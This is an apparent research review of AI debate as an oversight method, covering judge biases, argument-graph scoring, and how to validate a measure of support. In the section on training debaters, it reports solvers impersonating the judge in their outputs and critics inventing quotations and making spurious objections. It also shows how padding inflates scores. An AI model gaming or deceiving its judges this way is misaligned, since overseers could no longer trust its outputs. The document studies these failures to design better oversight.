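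The agent score difference also makes comparisons between protocols fairer. In consultancy, judges hear only the wrong side half the time, so their accuracy may be low because of how researchers assign the answers. If consultants choose their own answers, accuracy depends on how honest current models are. The agent score difference uses results from arguments for both the right and the wrong answer, so researchers don't have to assume which one the system would choose.

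In a debate between two copies of the same model that speak simultaneously, swapping the sides leaves the transcript unchanged, so p_F equals 1 − p_T. The agent score difference is then the log-odds the judge assigns to the true answer, which is another measure of the judge's accuracy. The new score therefore adds little when such debates are studied on their own, but it allows comparisons with other protocols.

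Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as judge. Some of the debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. They reported the results using a version based on Brier scores instead of logarithms, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge answering alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge's prior beliefs thus accounted for most of the reward for truth in debate. Consultancy did worse than no help, apparently because a consultant who could answer the judge's questions was persuasive on either side.

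Like an Elo rating, the agent score difference depends on the judge, so it does not measure how well the record supports an answer. Calculating S for the true and false answers in the same debates would help to show whether true answers score higher because the record supports them or because the judge dislikes the style in which models defend false ones. The test also relies on models arguing for false answers when told to, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might argue for them more effectively.

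## How far does presentation move a verdict when the evidence is fixed?

Rewriting one side's speeches without changing the evidence can show whether judges respond to style. Liu and colleagues did this with AI debates about detective stories and asked people to judge the debates. The stories have known culprits, and few judges are likely to have had prior opinions about who committed a fictional crime.

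### Four stories and 68 debates

Liu and colleagues took four short mysteries from a puzzle website. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the site's readers had found most suspicious. Each debater described the scene, made its accusation and then rebutted the other side, using only facts from the story. The judges read the debate but not the story.

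A content plan told the debaters which facts and conclusions to present in each speech. A style plan told them how to word the speech and how to connect the facts to the conclusion. The researchers first generated an ordinary debate for each story. They then had one side's accusation and rebuttal rewritten with one of four interventions:

- **Anchoring:** the debater makes one early point the reference point for the case and returns to it in the rebuttal.
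- **Fallacies:** the debater uses a faulty inference, such as a false choice between two explanations.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary facts in technical language, for example by calling a witness's mistake about the time a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Verbosity:** the debater makes a longer case with an additional reason.

Two versions of each intervention for each side make 16 rewritten debates per story. With the four ordinary debates, the total is 68.

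### Separating style from correctness

The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they picked the side accusing the culprit. Of these, 297 judged a rewritten debate and 72 an ordinary one.

The researchers used a swap design. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a web page about the project, describes this as moving the same "advantage" from one side to the other and checking whether the winner changes. If the researchers had rewritten only the correct side, they could not have told whether judges chose it for its style or its evidence.

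Call the first speaker A and the second B. Let X be 1 if A's speeches are the rewritten ones, −1 if B's are, and 0 in an ordinary debate. The model is

log-odds that the judge picks A = α + βX.

α is the judges' general tendency to pick A, and β is the effect of the rewriting. Side A accuses the culprit in two stories and the innocent suspect in the other two, and within each story A is rewritten in as many debates as B. A positive β therefore means judges moved towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was correct.

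The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. With A rewritten, the log-odds of A winning are α + β = 0.814, so A wins 69.3% of the time. With B rewritten, they are α − β = 0.082, and A wins 52.0% of the time. Moving the rewriting from B to A therefore raises A's share of wins by about 17 percentage points. Liu and colleagues report half of this gap, 8.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The rewritten side won about 58.6% of the rewritten debates, where 50% would mean no effect.

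The model assumes that rewriting helps A and B equally, but the effects look unequal in the raw percentages. Judges picked A in 70.8% of ordinary debates, 66.9% of those with A rewritten and 49.7% of those with B rewritten. A gained nothing from its own rewriting and lost 21 points from B's. With only 72 judges, the figure for ordinary debates has a margin of error of about ten points, so this pattern may be due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that verdicts depend on which side is rewritten than that rewriting beats plain argument.

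### What the 8.6 points estimate

| Intervention | Shift towards the rewritten side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four interventions had a statistically significant effect on its own. Each had only 72 to 76 judges, and the study found no evidence that their effects differ in size.

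The interventions also changed more than style. Jargon comes closest to changing only the wording, since it keeps the facts and reasons. Anchoring adds no facts, but it moves and repeats an earlier point. Verbosity adds evidence. In the short version of the researchers' example, muddy footprints connect Daniel to the garden. The long version adds that someone broke the latch on the rear gate and that a witness saw Daniel near it. A judge is right to find the longer case more convincing, and a good support measure would also score it higher.

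In a debate about the necklace, the verbose side accused an innocent colonel. One participant explained that they chose that side because the colonel's baggy suit had large pockets. The researchers' notes for this story list the pockets as the additional reason to suspect him, which is the kind of material the verbose version adds. The extra reason, rather than the extra length, may have persuaded this participant.

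The fallacy versions use the same facts but reason from them badly, so support should fall. If judges still moved towards them, that would be a worse failure than being swayed by jargon. Before the study, a language model rated every debate on six criteria, including logic, and both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30. The fallacious speeches also met this threshold. A speech could lose three of its five points for argumentation and still pass, so the model may have deducted points for the fallacies. Even so, if a fallacious case can count as "excellent" on its total score, that score would be a poor measure of support.

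The researchers also selected the rewritten debates for their effect. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. In one debate about a stolen trophy, rewriting the wrong side with jargon changed the vote from five to one for the correct side to unanimous for the wrong side. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of rewrites that had already worked on at least one model. A typical jargon-filled or long-winded speech would probably have a smaller effect.

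The opponent could not respond to the rewriting, because its speeches were unchanged from the ordinary debate. In a live debate, a good opponent could point out a false choice and put the jargon into plain words, which might reduce the effect.

The interval reflects uncertainty about the participants but not about the choice of stories. With only four stories, the effect in other debates could easily fall outside the interval.

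### Accuracy and the judges' explanations

In the ordinary debates, judges were right only about 51% of the time, no better than chance. Style can affect the verdict more when the evidence leaves judges undecided. If the shift in log-odds were the same in a one-sided debate, a side that normally wins 95% of the time would win 96.5% with its own speeches rewritten and 92.9% with its opponent's rewritten.

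Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which they attribute to speaking order. But that side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also come from the stories. The six model judges showed the opposite pattern in the ordinary debates, picking the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts when that side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second. Differences between the stories do not affect the 8.6 points, because the researchers rewrote both sides equally often within each story.

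The researchers also analysed 242 written explanations. Participants who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The advantage came from the necklace mystery, where the culprit's high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. In that story, 85% of those who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In the story about a missing quarterback, those who cited physical evidence did worse than the others, at 63% compared with 76%. Attention to physical evidence also did not protect participants from the effect of the rewriting, since 69% of those who relied on it chose the rewritten side when there was one.

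Judges rarely noticed the rewriting. About 55% reported bias in rewritten debates, and 49% did in ordinary ones. Judges who correctly named the rewritten side as the more biased had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the bias may have helped them resist it, but they answered after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

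### Length and order in model judges

Studies of model judges can separate length from content more cleanly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with versions padded only with filler. Llama and two other models preferred the padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all the models usually chose it. A judge that prefers longer answers may therefore be biased towards length or may be responding to more complete content.

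Results also depend on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 model judges on a standard set of chatbot questions, but warned against generalising to other tasks or scoring rules. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images as well as text, and some strongly preferred the wordier of two answers with the same meaning.

Jargon may affect models more than it affects people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one feature of an answer at a time and compared human preferences with those of reward models, which predict human preferences in RLHF. The reward models favored jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Rewrites that pass screening by model judges may therefore work less well on human judges.

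Order effects differ between models too. In *MM-JudgeBias*, reversing the order of two answers changed some models' preferences much more often than others'. In debates run by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o was more sensitive to speaking order than a small Qwen model, so stronger models are not always less affected by order.

The advantage can also go to the second speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that a judge favoured the second debater when the two spoke in turn. The second debater can answer the first in every round and has the last word, so some of its advantage may come from better rebuttals, which a support measure should count. Reversing the order of finished speeches tests only the effect of position, because the content of the speeches doesn't change.

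### More claims or better wording?

Persuasion experiments offer another way to tell content from style. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people, including elite competitive debaters, try to change strangers' opinions on British policy in text conversations. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, it moved opinions 4.1 percentage points more than they did.

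The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead fell to zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

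Length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, so this experiment alone cannot show which one mattered. Other results suggest it was the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims was also more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was. Confident language did not explain the AI's lead, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than people did.

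Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and counting only accurate claims explained less of the variation (75%) than counting all claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. These conversations had no opponent to challenge false claims, and participants reported their opinions rather than choosing between two debaters. Still, the results suggest that verbosity could have swayed judges in the detective debates by adding reasons, which judges may credit without checking.

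### What a style effect means for a support measure

A β of 0.366 multiplies the odds of a verdict for the rewritten side by about 1.44. In the till case, the Bayesian calculation gave claim C odds of 4 to 3, or a probability of 0.57. If a judge started from that figure and style had the same effect, rewriting the defence's speeches would lower the probability to 0.48, and rewriting the accuser's would raise it to 0.66. Rewriting the accuser's speeches instead of the defence's would therefore multiply the odds by about 2.1, slightly more than the customer's sighting does. An effect of this size could change the verdict in a close case but would rarely do so when the evidence strongly favours one side.

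The shift also limits how well a support measure can predict verdicts. Suppose style alone caused the whole shift and S gives both versions of a debate the same scores. S then predicts the same winner for both. Since A's share of the verdicts differs by about 17 points between the versions, at least 17% of judges would pick a different winner depending on the version, and S must be wrong about one of each such judge's two verdicts. It would miss at least 8.6% of all verdicts, however accurately it measured support.

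Those misses are also failures of judgement. If the evidence and reasoning are the same in both versions, a judge who changes sides has chosen the less supported answer in one of them, unless both answers are equally well supported. S might predict more of these verdicts if it included jargon and length, but it would then measure persuasiveness. Researchers who want better forecasts can add style to the regression as a separate predictor and leave S unchanged.

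## Does a measure still work once debaters are trained to raise it?

Researchers who find that S forecasts verdicts in ordinary debates have tested it only on arguments that nobody wrote to raise S. In such debates, the side with more supporting arguments often has more evidence, so even a crude count of arguments may forecast verdicts reasonably well. If developers reward debaters for a high S, the debaters can find more evidence or write more arguments from the evidence they have, and training favours whichever raises S more easily.

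Even without training, choosing the highest-scoring speech partly selects for errors in the score. Suppose a debater writes 100 drafts of a speech and submits the one with the highest score. Suppose also that each score is the draft's real support plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of the chosen draft's lead over a typical draft then comes from support and half from error. Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it changes how the model writes, which can lead it to arguments that would not have appeared in any of the 100 drafts.

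S stops predicting verdicts if the judge ignores the material debaters add to raise it. If the material sways the judge, S may keep predicting verdicts even though it no longer measures support. Accurate forecasts after training are therefore not enough to show that S still measures support.

### Restating an argument

A debater can easily pad an argument graph. Suppose a claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and has one supporting argument of strength 0.5. If the debater words that argument in three ways, the program counts three supporting arguments.

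| Supporters counted | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| The same argument in three wordings | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Three independent witnesses would justify a rise of this kind. Treating dependent evidence as independent is a familiar mistake, but a debater trained to raise the measure now has a reason to cause it.

Padding can change a claim's score even when both sides do it equally and the evidence stays the same. A claim with one supporter of strength 0.7 and one attacker of strength 0.3 scores 0.70 under DF-QuAD and 0.57 under quadratic energy. If each side states its argument ten times, the DF-QuAD score falls to 0.51 because the combined support and the combined attack are both close to 1. The quadratic energy score rises to 0.97 because the method adds the supporter's advantage of 0.4 ten times.

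### Training a model to write arguments for a formula

In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), Freedman and colleagues used a graph score as a training reward. As in ArgLLM, a language model (here Alibaba's Qwen3-8B) writes the arguments and DF-QuAD scores the claim from a neutral start, but a separate scoring model sets the base scores. A strength of at least 2/3 means "true", a strength of at most 1/3 means "false", and anything in between means "uncertain". Training has three phases:

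1. The scoring model learns to reproduce the scores that Qwen3-8B gives when prompted.
2. It then learns from claims with known labels. The target strength is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so the program can work out how to change each base score to bring the result closer to the target.
3. The scoring model stays fixed while the argument writer trains. The writer produces several sets of arguments for each claim, and training makes the sets with higher rewards more likely.

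The reward depends on whether the claim is labelled true or false. A true claim earns the full 100 points once its strength reaches 2/3, and a false claim earns them at 1/3 or below. Some padding therefore lowers the reward. If the claim in the table were false, the writer would get −25 points with one supporter and −81 with three wordings of it. Padding on the correct side can still raise the reward. A true claim with one supporter of strength 0.2 has a strength of 0.60 and earns 80 points, but putting the same supporter in two wordings raises the claim's strength to 0.68 and earns 100.

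Freedman and colleagues trained on 1,000 claims, split almost evenly between the three labels. They tested on 750 similarly balanced claims and on 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking collection AVeriTeC. Most of the AVeriTeC claims are false, so the figures for that set are averages of the accuracy on each label. Guessing would score about 33% on both sets.

| Method | Balanced set | AVeriTeC |
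|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers directly | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Untrained arguments, prompted scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Trained arguments, prompted scores | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Untrained arguments, trained scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Trained arguments, trained scores | 66.8% | 45.8% |

The trained scores in the table come from the version that did best on validation data. Most of the improvement comes from training the scores. Training the writer added 0.6 and 2.0 points with prompted scores and subtracted 0.9 and 0.2 points with trained ones. All four changes are well within the margins of error. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the trained writer's arguments may differ from those the scoring model was trained on. If so, this is a mild case of a measure losing accuracy when the arguments change.

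They checked the scores in two ways. First, they compared scores for paraphrases of the same argument and found that training made them more consistent. This is desirable, but it does not prevent padding, because the three wordings in the restatement example all score exactly 0.5 and still count three times. Second, they compared the scores with rankings of arguments from strongest to weakest, which GPT-5 wrote and Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed. The prompted scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with these rankings, and the trained scores in the table only 0.71. The more accurate scores were therefore worse at ordering individual arguments, although the use of synthetic rankings may partly explain this. Adding penalties for misordered arguments and inconsistent paraphrases raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the balanced set to 58.4%.

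The writer is prompted for "unique" arguments, but neither check tests whether the trained writer repeats itself more than the untrained one. Freedman and colleagues leave a comparison of the arguments before and after training to future work. Their result also provides little evidence about training on questions without known answers. Without labels, developers could reward only a high score for the assigned side, so padding would be rewarded whether or not the claim was true.

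### Training on verdicts

Some experiments train debaters to raise a different imperfect measure, the opinion of a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early positive result with models that are now old. Two copies of Llama 3 8B debated questions about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. After the debaters were trained, the judge was right four percentage points more often. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, in the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

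After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. The trained consultants became repetitive, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether the gains depended on the judge. Debaters' win rates with the training judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates when GPT-4o judged, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge.

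Two studies from 2026 used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and reached different results. In both, a solver proposes an answer, a critic may attack it, and a weaker model judges. Wells and colleagues found that training raised accuracy but also taught the critic to exploit the judge by making spurious objections. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking, which means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's errors. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF.

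Kenton and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results of this training.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The judge's verdicts therefore became a worse guide to correctness, and a support measure should be expected to fail in the same way if debaters are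 trained to raise it.

With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver kept most of its gains. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. The 2.1-point gain from adding a critic is small, and the reported 99.9% probability that debate was better is too high, because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. The later decline without a critic matters more, because on questions with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training to avoid it.

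Two of their side results bear on support measures. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, even though pairwise comparison may make raters more consistent. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, learning to convince the judge carried over to new questions more readily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A formula that counts restatements would have the same weakness on every question, since a debater can restate an argument on any topic.

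### Can a rewarded opponent keep the score honest?

One reply is that padding should not survive in a debate, because the opponent is rewarded for exposing it. The comparison between solvers with and without a critic supports this, as does the repetitiveness of Arnesen and colleagues' consultants. But the critic is a trained debater too, and it is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one.

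In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's objections kept getting longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often conceded at the start of training, but it rarely did by the end.

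The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. But the reply relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

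These findings reduce the difference between the two 2026 studies, since critics made spurious objections in both. Kenton and colleagues attribute the remaining difference partly to the task. Wells and colleagues' model had already nearly mastered its problems, so they limited how long it could reason, whereas the Gemini model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. That explanation is untested, and the studies also used different models. Carro and colleagues, who cite both studies, describe preventing the exploitation of judges as an open challenge.

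It is also unclear whether the opponent needs a reward. The research group Arcadia Alignment used selection to imitate training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, acting as judge, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers calculated what would happen if the solver submitted the highest-scoring of up to 20 solutions. On programming problems, this selection raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy when the judge saw no critique. Giving the judge an ordinary critique to read reversed the fall in accuracy. Using the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

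So a critic may help mainly by showing the judge where to look, without any competition to expose flaws. But the main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the group says the results cannot settle whether optimising the critic helps. Selection is also limited to arguments that the untrained model already writes. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, solvers trained against a critic that did not learn did no better than solvers with no critic, which suggests a critic has to adapt as the solver changes.

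*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives further, theoretical reasons for caution. It shows that making debaters compete can be worse for learning than making them cooperate, and that slight noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately. The argument writer trained by Freedman and colleagues is closer to the cooperative design, because one model writes both sides and is rewarded for the right answer.

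None of these experiments rewarded opposing debaters with a graph score, so the case for an opponent there depends on how the formula treats a restatement once it has been exposed. In the earlier example, three wordings of one argument raised a claim's score to 0.94. If the opponent attacks the two extra wordings as repetitions, and each attack has a strength of 0.6, DF-QuAD lowers the score to 0.84, still well above the correct 0.75. Attacks of strength 0.9 lower it to 0.77.

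Strong attacks also work against honest evidence. Two independent witnesses of strength 0.5 would raise the claim's strength to 0.88, and a false accusation of copying, of strength 0.9, would reduce it to 0.76. The protection therefore depends on the accusation's base score, and whoever sets that score has to find out whether the second witness is repeating the first. A critic rewarded for lowering the claim's strength has a reason to make the accusation whether or not it is true.

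## Which tests would validate a measure of support?

If a false accusation of copying lowers a score as much as a true one, the score is not measuring support, even if it predicts verdicts well. Psychologists call how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea for traits such as anxiety, where no single observation can show whether a test is right. Neither a verdict nor a correct answer can show whether a measure of support is right, because judges make mistakes and a correct answer can be poorly supported. Researchers therefore have to work out how such a measure should behave in different situations and check whether it does.

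Validation can start from an imperfect standard. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It then proved more consistent than that sense, and physicists found a theory that explained why it worked. A support measure could likewise gain trust at first by agreeing with careful judges, and later be used to check their judgments.

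AI researchers often don't validate their measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Schimmack makes a similar criticism of psychology in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, arguing that the validity of many popular measures is unknown because few researchers quantify it.

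### Repeated scoring

Different scorers should give the same record similar scores. To test this, several people and several models from different developers score each record separately, without seeing the verdict. The intraclass correlation measures their agreement as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between records rather than between scorers.

Averaging over scorers raises this figure. If six scorers each have a reliability of 0.4, their average has a reliability of 0.8. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) describes that level as conventionally acceptable. A measure fails if the reliability of its average score stays below 0.8 even with the largest practical number of scorers.

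A program that imitates human raters also needs to be judged against how well one person's ratings correlate with the average of the others'. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses this correlation as the level of a typical human rater. It also treats the intraclass correlation of the averaged ratings as the highest correlation a perfect model could reach. Under the usual assumptions, the limit is the square root of that value, so an intraclass correlation of 0.8 allows a model to reach a correlation of up to 0.89.

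Larger models do not necessarily agree more with human raters. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared human and model ratings of debate speeches. Qwen-72B agreed with the human raters more than the raters agreed with one another, but GPT-4o agreed with them less than the much smaller Qwen-7B did.

### Forecasting verdicts

A support measure should also improve forecasts of verdicts on debates that nobody used to develop it. The comparison has to include everything that could predict the verdict more cheaply:

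log-odds that the judge picks A = α + β[S(A) − S(B)] + γP + δL + ηO + θM.

P is the log-odds that the judge gave A before the debate, and L is the logarithm of the ratio of A's length to B's. O is 1 if A speaks first and −1 if B does. M is the log-odds that a language model gives A after reading the whole debate. Researchers fit the equation to one set of debates with and without the S term, then compare the two versions on another set. All debates on the same question must go into the same set, or the equation could predict well only because it was fitted to other debates on that question.

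The statistic is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual verdict. A forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.22 if it is right and 1.61 if it is wrong, while a forecast of 50% always has a loss of 0.69. Accuracy counts correct forecasts of 51% and 99% as equally good, but log loss is lower for confident forecasts that are right and much higher for confident forecasts that are wrong. The measure fails if adding S does not lower the average log loss, or if the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero. Cronbach and Meehl place the burden of proof on the test, so an unclear result does not validate the measure.

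*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) used this kind of comparison for discussions among copies of one model. It measured forecasts by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it. Features known before the discussion gave an AUC of 0.669, and adding changes in the first round raised it to 0.768. Each forecast came from an equation fitted to other debates. Treating all debates on one question as a single unit barely changed the interval for the gain.

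The judge's prior needs careful measurement. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated data in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the link between sales and deaths. But if the only control is people's rating of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, ice cream sales still appear to predict deaths in 92% of simulations. A single question about which answer a judge favours may be just as noisy. If judges' priors also agree with S, the part of the prior that the question misses will look like an effect of support.

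More data makes this error worse, because the leftover effect is easier to detect in a larger sample. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, where the measures have a reliability of 0.8, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives a false positive 9% of the time with 300 observations. In another, with 30,000 observations and weaker correlations, the rate is 25%. Researchers can ask about the prior in several ways and use a statistical model that allows for the remaining measurement error.

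The direct model forecast M raises a different problem because the model has read the arguments, so its forecast may already reflect how well they support each side. If S adds nothing to M, S may be worthless, or M may already contain the same information. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the same statistical test applies in both situations, so the regression result can't show which is true. Researchers should therefore report the result with and without M. S is useful for forecasting if it adds to M, but if it adds only to the other predictors, support may still influence judges.

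### How much of a verdict anyone could predict

Judges disagree, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. Suppose two judges of the same debate agree 75% of the time, and all debates are equally hard. If each judge independently picks the more popular side with probability m, they agree when both pick it or both reject it:

m² + (1 − m)² = 0.75.

The solution is m = (1 + √0.5)/2, or about 0.854. No method can be more accurate than always picking the more popular side, so forecasts of a single verdict can be right at most about 85% of the time.

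The limit is lower if some debates are harder than others. Suppose judges are unanimous in half of the debates and split evenly in the rest. They still agree 75% of the time overall, but the best forecast is right in all of the first half and only 50% of the second, or 75% overall. An agreement rate of 75% therefore puts the limit between 75% and 85%. A forecast that uses the individual judge's prior can exceed this limit because it can predict which judges will dissent.

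Estimating the limit requires several verdicts on each debate. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues collected suitable data for *This House Debates AI*, in which five independent raters judged each of 100 debates between Llama 3.1 and experienced human debaters. If the agreement rate were near 75%, a sample of that size would measure it to within about five percentage points, which would put the limit for equally hard debates between 82% and 89%.

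Some disagreement also comes from inattentive judges, and there are several ways to correct for it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) finds that the choice of method can change the estimated limit substantially. It therefore reports a program as reaching a given share of the limit only if this holds under the least favourable estimate.

### When is a gain larger than chance?

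The argument graph of Han and colleagues got 31 more verdicts right than a direct forecast, out of 2,186. Cases on which both methods were right or both were wrong reveal nothing about which is better. Only the forecasts that the graph changed matter. If the graph were no better than the direct forecast, each change would be equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, like a coin toss. The net gain from n tosses has a standard deviation of √n, so a gain of 31 is significant at the 5% level if

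31 ≥ 1.96 × √n,

which means n can be at most about 250. With 249 changes, for example, the graph would have made 140 corrections and 109 new errors. If it had changed 500 forecasts, a net gain of 31 would be unremarkable.

The graph changed 58 forecasts where the direct forecast was confident. In the other cases, it produced a net gain of 39 correct verdicts. The total number of changed forecasts therefore stays within the limit only if the graph introduced at most 76 new errors in those other cases.

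Even that may be too generous, because the calculation assumes the cases are independent. Han and colleagues turned each of 250 Wikipedia discussions into two cases, one with the true outcome and one with a false one. If all changes came in pairs that succeeded or failed together, the limit would fall from 250 to 125. For each comparison, *PEAR* (2026), a study of discussions between several models, reports the share of changed answers that were improvements, with a confidence interval, and studies of support measures should do the same.

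### Removing evidence

Forecasting tests can't rule out that S and the verdict share some unmeasured cause. An experiment can, because researchers randomly assign judges to different versions of a debate. They create the second version by deleting a key piece of evidence or a rebuttal from the record, then rescore it. The score and the verdicts should move in the same direction, and larger changes in the score should go with larger changes in the verdicts.

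The till case shows how we could also use such a test to choose between measures. The table gives each measure's score for claim C, that the clerk took the money.

| Version of the record | Bayesian calculation | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Without (b), three employees knew the code | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Without (d), the colleague's alibi | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

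With the numbers used earlier, the Bayesian calculation implies that losing (b) hurts the clerk more than losing the alibi. Both graph formulas imply the opposite. If judges convicted far more often without the alibi than without (b), either the Bayesian calculation or the probabilities used in it would be wrong for this case.

Deleting a passage also shortens the speech and may leave the other side replying to a point that nobody made. Researchers should instead replace the passage with a neutral one of the same length and remove any replies to the original. They also need a comparison version with an irrelevant passage replaced. The measure fails if verdicts do not change in line with the score, or if they change just as much when the irrelevant passage is replaced.

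### Rewording

Rewording a speech without changing its evidence or reasoning should not affect S. The swap design used by Liu and colleagues suits this test if independent readers confirm that the two versions make the same points. Verdicts may still change, but that would not count against S.

The test measures the average change in S(A) when the rewording moves from B's speeches to A's. A result could be "not significant" only because the sample is small, so researchers should decide in advance the largest change they would ignore, say 0.02. The measure fails if the 95% interval for the average change extends beyond 0.02 in either direction. Large rises and falls could also cancel out and leave an average near zero, so the typical size of the change must be no larger than when the same text is scored twice.

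The same test should cover restated arguments. If a debater makes one point in three wordings, S should count it once. UK AISI said it knew of no earlier experiments on how small changes affect oversight protocols with human judges.

### Finding the truth where judges err

On questions with known answers, the side with the higher score should usually be the correct one. But a measure that copied the judges' majority verdicts would also pass this test if the judges were good. Questions that most judges got wrong can distinguish a sound measure from a copy, because a sound measure should often be right on them and a copy would always be wrong.

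This test requires debates whose records contain enough evidence for the true answer, because S should favour the other side if the honest debater left out the decisive point. Readers who know the answer can select these debates before anyone calculates S. The statistic is the share of the judges' mistakes in which S favours the true answer, and the measure fails if that share is not clearly above 50%.

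A language model that computes S may be able to pick the correct answer without the record. Researchers can test this by giving it only the question and the two answers. If it picks the correct one much more than half the time, its success on the full record is not evidence that it can assess support.

### New judges, new topics and trained debaters

A measure that passes every test on one collection of debates may still fail on another. Researchers therefore test it, with its formula and coefficients fixed, on judges, topics and protocols that were not used to develop it. The measure fails if its log loss is no longer lower than that of the simpler predictors.

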